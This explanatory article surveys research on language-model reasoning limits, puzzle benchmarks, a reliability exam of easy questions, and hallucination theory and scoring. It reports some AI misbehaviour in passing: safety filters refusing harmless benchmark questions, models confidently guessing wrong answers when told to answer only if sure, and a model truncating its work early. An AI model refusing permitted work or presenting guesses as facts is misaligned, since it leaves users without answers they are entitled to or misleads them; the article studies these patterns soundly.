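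Adding an irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. Clauses like this lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and by about 17 for o1-preview, the best reasoning model in the test. However, such clauses change more than a problem's surface details. Nearly every number in a school maths problem matters, so a model trained on such problems has some reason to use the five, although a careful reader would not subtract them.

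Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse" in 2023. They trained models on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and then asked who had composed it. The models could not answer, although they could repeat the fact in the order in which they had learned it. They also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The invented facts are better evidence, because GPT-4's results may reflect how many more web pages discuss a celebrity such as Tom Cruise than discuss his mother.

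This is a failure of recall rather than logic, because models can usually reverse the sentence about Hawthorne when it is in the prompt. A newer model can therefore avoid the problem by looking up the fact before answering, even if its training has left the same gap.

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2024) kept the form of an argument and changed its subject. "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, though its conclusion is true. Models judged validity more accurately when it matched the believability of the conclusion, and so did people who took the same test. Song and colleagues list this among several biases that models share with people. The result shows that content affects how models reason about logic, but not that models lack something people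 have.

The models in these three experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and of the three groups only Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models.

### Easy tasks made longer or simpler

In 2025, other researchers wrote programs that generate easy tasks of any length, including counting, logic problems, proofs and travel planning. Increasing a setting, such as the length of a document or the number of variables, adds work without requiring new ideas. Reasoning models failed at these tasks for much the same reasons as older models. They took statistical shortcuts, made mistakes in intermediate steps and had trouble with long texts.

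The same group also made famous puzzles trivial, for example by making the boat in a river puzzle big enough to carry everyone at once. Models that did very well on the original puzzles tended to fail the trivial ones, and their errors suggested that they were remembering the originals. Yet they could solve problems with the same logic but a different description. This is stronger evidence of dependence on surface form than failure at a longer task, because the altered puzzle is easier and the only obstacle is its resemblance to a familiar one.

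### Apple's growing puzzles

In June 2025, a group at Apple that included four of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic published the best-known experiment with growing puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that come in any size:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.
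- Checker jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River crossing: take n actors and their n agents across in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, together with versions that do not write out their reasoning before answering. Each model answered every puzzle 25 times, using up to 64,000 tokens each time, and a program checked every move.

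On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and on medium ones the reasoning models were ahead. On large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Close to that point they began writing less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

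The number of moves did not predict which puzzles were hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at river crossings with three pairs, which take only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few of the larger river crossings in training because the web has few examples of them.

### Impossible crossings and long lists of moves

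*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the most widely shared reply, appeared within days. Lawsen wrote it with Claude Opus. The Decoder reports that he meant it as a joke and that it contains many errors, but some of its objections are sound.

No one can get six or more pairs across the river in a boat with three seats. Shojaee and colleagues included these unsolvable puzzles and counted the models as failing them. They dropped these cases from their revised paper, though in their reply to critics they referred to a change in the puzzle's structure rather than the lack of a solution. The main finding about this puzzle still holds, because most of the models they tested already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

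Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens allows 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all towers of more than 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggests that the models stopped listing moves early, and quotes one that did so "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain wrong moves, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

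Lawsen asked several models to write a short computer program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Since this program is a standard textbook exercise, the result shows that the models know the procedure, but it is weak evidence of whether they could have devised it or could carry it out by hand.

Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a broader objection in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. The Decoder quotes him asking why anyone should judge a model without its tools when ordinary chatbots can already run code. He also saw the shorter reasoning on large puzzles as "evidence of good judgment on the part of the models", because it avoided thousands of error-prone steps. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a maths teacher who forbids software already knows the answer and wants to see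 whether the student understands. Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different questions. Performance with tools matters to someone who needs a puzzle solved, but it would not show whether the network itself can follow a long procedure.

### The puzzles rerun

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times per setting. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and continued from where the model had stopped, so no single answer was long. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so output limits were not the main cause of the failures.

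The model also wrote less per request on towers it could not solve, even though each request asked for only a few moves. This counts against Chan's explanation, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

The results for river crossings were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved crossings with as many as 100 pairs in a four-seat boat. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over a pair at a time, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. For 100 pairs, this routine takes 197 crossings. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, where the routine does not work. The researchers' explanation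 of this pattern is unreliable, because they attribute many solutions to cases that have none under the rule they gave earlier.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little difficulty with two-seat boats, which Shojaee and colleagues had used for their three-pair crossings, so the failure they found was specific to the models they tested. Models struggled with eight disks in both studies.

### Small errors over many moves

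A model could fail at eight disks without misunderstanding the puzzle at all. Suppose it gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting every move right is then

- 0.99³¹ ≈ 73% for five disks,
- 0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 8% for eight disks,
- 0.99¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.003% for ten disks.

This looks like a sudden collapse on a graph plotted against the number of disks, even though the accuracy per move never changes. Asking for a few moves at a time does not help, because all 255 moves still have to be right.

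*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation. Models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle in which the disks had random labels instead of the usual numbering by size, so that memorised solutions would be useless. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, much as a formula for accumulating small errors predicted.

The explanation also accounts for one of Apple's more puzzling results, because telling models the procedure will not help if they go wrong in carrying it out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers gave models both the plan and the necessary knowledge, but accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in the text. Writing out reasoning reduced this effect and allowed much longer runs. A constant error rate is therefore a simplification, but the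 failures still came from execution.

Shojaee and colleagues object that the collapse remains when DeepSeek-R1 always picks the most probable token. It then failed completely at eight disks, while with random sampling it was right 18% of the time at eight and failed completely at nine. This rules out random sampling as the cause, but it doesn't rule out accumulated mistakes, because a model can make mistakes without random sampling.

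The results on checkers are a better objection. With four checkers on each side, the solution takes 24 moves, and a model that got each move right 99% of the time would finish 79% of its attempts. The accuracy of the tested models was already collapsing at that size. They must have got individual moves wrong much more often than in the Tower of Hanoi, and the accumulation of errors does not explain why.

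If the errors in the Tower of Hanoi are occasional slips, checking each move should remove them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits the 20-disk puzzle into single moves and has several runs of a model vote on each one. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. People designed the split, so the model did not solve the puzzle alone. Voting worked because the most common answer for each move was right. In the Alice puzzle the most common answer was often wrong, and voting would have selected it.

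### Newer models on the same puzzles

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles at rising levels of difficulty. How well a model did on one puzzle was a poor predictor of how it did on another. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level. GPT-5 Pro failed there but got furthest at checker jumping, and it solved every level of a logic task that most of the others failed from the third level onwards. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube.

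Utsho and colleagues argue that real reasoning would get worse gradually, so a sharp drop suggests pattern matching. But the formula they give for accumulating errors predicts a sharp drop even if accuracy per move stays steady. They also count an answer as a collapse if the model does not finish within its token budget. For both reasons, their results show where these models failed but do not establish why.

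Gemini 3 Pro did well on block-stacking puzzles similar to one of Apple's four. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that its written reasoning grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas the models Apple tested had cut theirs short. Gemini also maintained its performance when the researchers disguised the wording, which should have made a model that depended on familiar phrases do much worse.

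An experiment that changes only irrelevant details can show that a model's answers depend on them. GPT-4's results on Alice's family are a clear example, and they remain valid however well later models do. But tests of existing models cannot show that a limit is permanent. In the Alice variants, large models without written reasoning averaged below 20%, while o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70%. To argue that a failure will last, someone would need a theory of its cause and a reason to think that further training, more written reasoning or outside checks cannot remove that cause.

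## A benchmark of easy questions asked many times

The car wash question is only one question, and the Tower of Hanoi stops being easy as disks are added. Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, wanted to measure how consistently models answer many kinds of easy questions. Their test, Humanity's First Exam, has 544 questions in 136 families of four. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, which produced 58,752 answers.

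The name plays on *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which measures capability with 2,500 extremely difficult academic questions. The First Exam measures reliability instead.

### How the team chose its questions

Kelly and colleagues began with social media posts that showed models failing at simple tasks. They assembled 500 trial questions from these and other sources and sorted them into 23 skills, such as counting objects in a picture or putting a list in order. They then wrote new questions that each tested one skill. A question had to be easy to explain and need no special knowledge, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd.

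In May and June 2026 the team also ran every candidate question four times on each of five models, and kept only those with at least one wrong answer among the 20. This left 321 "seed" questions.

The team expanded the seeds into families by writing variants that need the same skill. In one family, the seed shows words in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter of each word. The variants use new pictures and ask about each word's third letter, every vowel, or each word's second consonant. They are different questions rather than rewordings, since their answers differ and finding a consonant arguably takes an extra step. At least one of seven models (the original five and two newer ones) had to fail each variant.

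Four people then answered each seed without calculators, web search or other aids. Kelly and colleagues removed 64 of the 315 remaining families because fewer than three of the four people got the seed right. They removed another 115 after an audit, mostly for ambiguity, mistakes in the answer key or variants that changed the task. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that faulty answer keys are common in popular benchmarks and can hide real failures.

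People answered the 136 remaining seeds correctly 90.8% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because the team had used the same answers to remove the hardest seeds. The four people did not answer the variants, so three-quarters of the final test has no human score.

As with the car wash question, the results do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only questions that at least one model got wrong. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so it could not have picked questions because those models got them wrong, but they may share weaknesses with earlier models. Of the seven models that the team used to select variants, three were Google's, three Anthropic's and one OpenAI's. That mix may have made the test easier for OpenAI's newer models, which took three of the top four places.

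Even without this kind of selection, a benchmark score is hard to convert into an everyday error rate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats a model's knowledge as a line of tasks with gaps between the points where the model is certain. The average uncertainty inside a gap of length X is X/6. If there are two gaps, of lengths 1 and 9, a benchmark that weights them equally gives an average uncertainty of (1/6 + 9/6)/2 ≈ 0.83. But users' tasks fall in the long gap 90% of the time, so the average uncertainty for users is 0.1 × 1/6 + 0.9 × 9/6 ≈ 1.37. Equal weighting therefore makes a model look better than users find it. Choosing questions that models fail has the opposite effect, and nobody knows the net effect in the First Exam.

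### Scores for one success and for no failures

Researchers who test models on programming often measure capability by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts are right, to measure reliability in work such as customer service. *T1-Bench* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, reports both.

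If a model answers a question n times and c of the answers are right, the estimates are

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and is zero if k is larger than n. The First Exam uses n = 6 and k = 4, so there are 15 ways to choose. If five of the six answers are right, only five of the 15 choices avoid the wrong one, and pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every choice includes a right answer, so pass@4 is 100%.

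For a family of four questions, Kelly and colleagues combine the scores:

- family pass^4 = the product of the four questions' pass^4 scores
- family pass@4 = 1 − the product of the four values of (1 − pass@4)

Family pass^4 estimates the chance that all 16 answers, four to each question, are right. The measure is severe, since a model that gives 23 right answers out of 24 in a family scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%. Family pass@4 estimates the chance that at least one of the 16 is right. It is very lenient, because a model that can answer only one of the four questions still scores 100% if it always gets that one right.

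Small error rates compound over 16 answers as they do over the moves of a long puzzle. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). Real models usually do better because their mistakes cluster on the same questions, so fewer families contain an error. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, was right 97.3% of the time on a single try and scored 86.9% on family pass^4.

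### Results for 18 models

The table shows eight of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning effort that the team tested.

| Model | One try (pass@1) | All 4 on one question (pass^4) | At least 1 of 16 (family pass@4) | All 16 (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 100% | 85.8% |
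| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. This stricter test also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on all 16. The order near the top is uncertain because the margins of error (±4.3 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and ±5.2 for GPT-6.2 Sol) overlap.

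Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the ability. They base this on family pass@4, on which a model can get a perfect score without being able to answer every question. Their conclusion does not fit the best model they tested well. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one try, 97.9% when one correct answer in four tries was enough, and 97.5% when all four had to be correct. These scores are so close because it got roughly 11 of the 544 questions wrong practically every time and nearly all the others right every time. The weaker models were much less consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 83.6% when one correct answer in four was enough and 52.6% when all four had to be correct.

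Scores on the test have risen quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 51.7% on family pass^4, though it was at a disadvantage because it was one of the models the team had used to select questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team had not used to select questions, scored 54.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable improved from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2.

In about 5% of the failures, the model gave no answer, mostly because a safety filter blocked the reply or the model reached its length limit first. Only Anthropic's models had blocked replies. Kelly and colleagues call these refusals and count them as failures because the questions are harmless. That makes sense for someone who needs an answer, but a refusal does not mislead anyone as a wrong answer can. Counting every such non-answer as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5 from 63.0% to 67.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 from 73.7% to 76.9%. Only three pairs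 of neighbouring models in the ranking would change places.

Google's role gives reason to suspect favouritism. Its researchers tested their own company's models against rivals, used Gemini to make many of the pictures, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark the answers. But OpenAI's models led both overall and on the questions with pictures, so any favouritism was not enough to put Google first. The team also had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, and it judged only 3% of them possibly right. The review did not cover answers marked right, so it could not catch wrong answers that Gemini had accepted.

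The team published only 112 of the questions to keep most of the test out of training data. Google is also looking for new questions. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail.

### Pictures, extra thinking and familiar riddles

Pictures accompany 58% of the questions, and models did worse on these. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on families with text only and 64% to 89% on families with pictures, again counting a family as correct only if all 16 answers were right. Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). When a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had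 a single wrong element 40% of the time. Models repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring.

Because Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the models tested, Kelly and colleagues had Gemini 4 Carbon repeat the sorting. The two models assigned the same cause in 84% of cases, and the visual share in Gemini's sorting was 72%.

The 73% figure mainly describes weaker models, because they made most of the mistakes. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave about a third of all the wrong answers, while GPT-6.2 Astra gave about 1%. Poor vision was a common weakness, but not for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 90.2% on the vision families, 88.9% on reasoning and language, and 98.3% on maths and symbols.

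Letting a model write more reasoning before it answered helped mostly with text. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 63.1% to 80.5%. Its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Across the 18 models, extra effort added an average of 28.5 points on questions with strict rules for the answer and 1.9 points on counting objects. This is probably because written steps help a model keep track of letters and rules but cannot correct its misreading of a picture.

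The extra effort did not measurably help Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 86.8% at low effort and 85.8% at the highest setting, a difference well within the margin of error. Gemini 3.6 Flash gained most from the first step, rising from 8.0% without reasoning to 36.6% at low effort, and then to 44.7% at high effort. In 42 of the 132 cases in which a model slipped while carrying out a simple text procedure, it worked out the right result and then wrote down a different one. Nearly all of the 132 slips came from the smallest models.

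In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle although the question had changed the riddle's key condition. Models that failed simplified river-crossing puzzles made the same kind of mistake. People also accepted false premises. When one seed asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

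Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether a hedge is a useful warning of a mistake.

### One failure says little about the next question

A model that lacks the skill a family tests should fail all four questions. This was unusual among the 12 best models. Each of them made all its mistakes on a single question in 61% to 85% of the families where it made any. On its own, this is weak evidence against a missing skill, because rare failures seldom coincide even when they have a common cause.

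A better test is to compare the results with what independent failures would produce. Gemini 4 Carbon's average pass^4 on a single question was 93.8%. If its failures on the questions in a family were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in 77.4% of families (0.938⁴). If it always failed either every question in a family or none, the figure would be 93.8%. The actual figure was 80.5%, only about a fifth of the way from 77.4% to 93.8%. The 12 best models scored between 1.9 and 7.8 points above the figure for independent failures.

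Repeated runs of the same question were much less independent. If all 16 answers had been independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's single-try score of 95.6% would have meant a family score of only 49% (0.956¹⁶).

Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variant, but only 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. Random slips would not cluster on one question like this, so something in its picture or wording must be hard for models in general, although a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern. The team's auditors found the question clear and its answer correct, but the four people who tested the seeds never tried it because it was a variant.

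The team kept only variants that made a model fail, which may have made siblings look less alike than they usually are. This selection favours questions with some unusual trap, and the trap may differ between siblings. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who tries out a model on a few examples before relying on it, because a correct answer to one question is weak evidence that the model will answer a very similar one correctly.

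### People and models find different questions hard

People did best on the kinds of question that models did worst on. The team tested 315 seeds on people, who were right 76% of the time on maths and symbols, 77% on reasoning and language, and 84% on vision. The models' single-try accuracy on the final seeds was highest on maths and symbols, at 98%, and lowest on vision, at 83%. Across 19 narrower skills, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest skills for people and the hardest for models.

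The percentages for people and models come from different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. The five models used to select the seeds showed the same order on all 315, which makes the reversal more convincing. Part of it may still come from the selection. Models are so good at text that they only get fiddly text questions wrong, and people make mistakes on those too. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three out of four people missed one or added one. Models can get a picture question wrong even when it isn't fiddly for people.

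Even among the final seeds, the number of people who solved a question did not predict whether models would solve it. The models were right 89% of the time on seeds that all four people had solved and 93% of the time on seeds that three had solved.

The results also don't show that people are more accurate overall. Twelve of the 18 models beat the human figure of 90.8% on a single try, although the models' scores also cover the variants. On SimpleBench, an older test of trick questions in text, people scored 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The human score comes from nine people, too few for a gap of less than two points to mean much.

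Kelly and colleagues asked each person each seed only once, so there is no human score for getting all 16 answers in a family right. That score could not exceed about 90.8%, because nobody can be right on all 16 more often than they are right on one, and it would be lower if people ever made different mistakes on different tries. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%. The difference is within the margin of error, and people with a calculator or more incentive to check their work would probably do better. But the test provides no evidence that an unaided person answers these questions more reliably than the best model.

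## Tests of factual accuracy and of admitting ignorance

Most questions in Humanity's First Exam can be solved from the question and its picture. But a model can't work out a fact like someone's date of birth if it has never read it. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

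The model did not know the date, guessed instead of saying so, and contradicted itself. Not knowing is the least harmful of these three faults, because a user who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere. Guessing is worse, since an invented date looks just like a real one. Contradiction at least reveals the guessing, because anyone who asks three times and gets three different dates knows that at least two are wrong.

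### Where false statements come from

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to pretraining. They link writing valid statements to judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can be used to judge validity roughly, because it gives every statement a probability, and statements with a high probability can be counted as valid.

They imagine a test for this judge. Half the statements come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half are random picks from a set of |E| plausible errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

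err ≥ 2J − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that the model writes an error,
- J is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong,
- |V| is the number of valid statements,
- δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that they make up.

If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects valid statements, these make up some share of the training text, and the model gives about the same share of its probability (to within δ) to everything the judge rejects. Each rejected valid statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements can account for little of that share, and the rest goes to errors.

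For dates, |V|/|E| is small because there are far more wrong answers than right ones. Pretraining tends to make δ small too, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability up or down would reduce the training penalty. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense.

If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, nothing in it distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the judge does no better than chance. J is then about 1/2 and, by the formula, the error rate for such people is close to 100%.

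Nobody can count the facts missing from a training text, but a method devised by Alan Turing estimates how often they will come up. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The model may well have memorised the facts it saw once, but the number of such facts indicates how many it never saw.

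The exact bound is looser. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of examples whose question appears only once and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays, with sr = 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. It can't be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above sr.

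This bound applies only to facts that follow no pattern. DeepSeek-V3 made a different kind of error, one not caused by a missing fact, when it counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors like DeepSeek-V3's to a model that is poorly suited to the task.

The theory also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that belongs to the source of the training text. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate only when it produced something absent from Wikipedia, even if Wikipedia was wrong. The 2025 version assumes error-free training text, and Kalai and colleagues expect the mistakes in real text to make hallucination worse.

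Hallucination is not inevitable. A program that answered from a fixed list of questions and answers, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. But it would predict text very poorly, which is why pretraining doesn't produce such a program.

### How marking rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" where it would otherwise invent an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this, because most of them give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank.

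Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A model whose guess is 30% likely to be right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing, so guessing is better than leaving a blank. This would be true even if the chance were 1%. If the test instead deducts a point for a wrong answer, the 30% guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and the model should leave a blank.

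Guessing can raise a model's leaderboard score considerably when wrong answers carry no penalty. Two models might each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One leaves the remaining 40 blank and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 12 of the 40 right and scores 72, despite giving 28 false answers. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the second model would score 72 − 28 = 44.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state how confident a model needs to be before answering. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, which does not match its own formula.)

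"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine mark answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Humanity's Last Exam counts a missing answer as a failure.

The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that guessing raises scores. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which a developer changed the marking and hallucinations fell. Developers can also reward a model for admitting ignorance during training, however leaderboards are scored, so a paper written mostly at OpenAI may put too much of the blame on other people's tests.

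### What AA-Omniscience measures

One benchmark that does penalise wrong answers is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. Models answer without web search or other tools. They are told to answer only if confident, and that no answer is better than a wrong one.

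One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A grading model marks "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, and it marks a reply such as "I'm not certain" as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
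- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. A model that answers nearly every question correctly can therefore have a high rate and still make few false statements.

This figure is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not answer correctly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as incorrect answers divided by all answers. That definition cannot be right, because the article gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which add up to more than 100%. The model gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives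 roughly the net score of 13 that the article also reports.

A wrong answer may also be a falsehood that the model learned from its training text and has good reason to be confident in, rather than a guess. Models answer each AA-Omniscience question only once, so the results don't show which wrong answers were learned and which were made up.

The net score also has a weakness, because a model that never answers anything scores zero. Such a model would have ranked fourth out of 36 in November 2025, when only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly (39% against 36%), but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions.

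### Scores in autumn 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives figures for Google's two models and Claude Opus 5.5, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. The results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 in first place.

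| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 65–79% | 59% | about 12–20% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

The figures marked "about" follow from the published ones, because the net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers. The articles don't give GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy, but they rank it second to Claude Fable 5.2, so its accuracy falls between that model's and Claude Opus 5.5's.

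GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% therefore means it gave wrong answers to at most about a fifth of all questions. It still guessed far more than the Gemini models, although it was told to answer only if confident. Gemini 4 Argon made very few false statements, but it gave the fewest right answers of the five.

Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The net score deducts one point per wrong answer, which suits Claude Fable 5.2. With the nine-point penalty that goes with a 90% threshold, Claude Fable 5.2 would fall to about −29, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 16 and Gemini 4 Argon would lead with about 29. This assumes that the models would answer as before, but some might leave more questions blank if they knew about the penalty.

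A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. The third-lowest on the results page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

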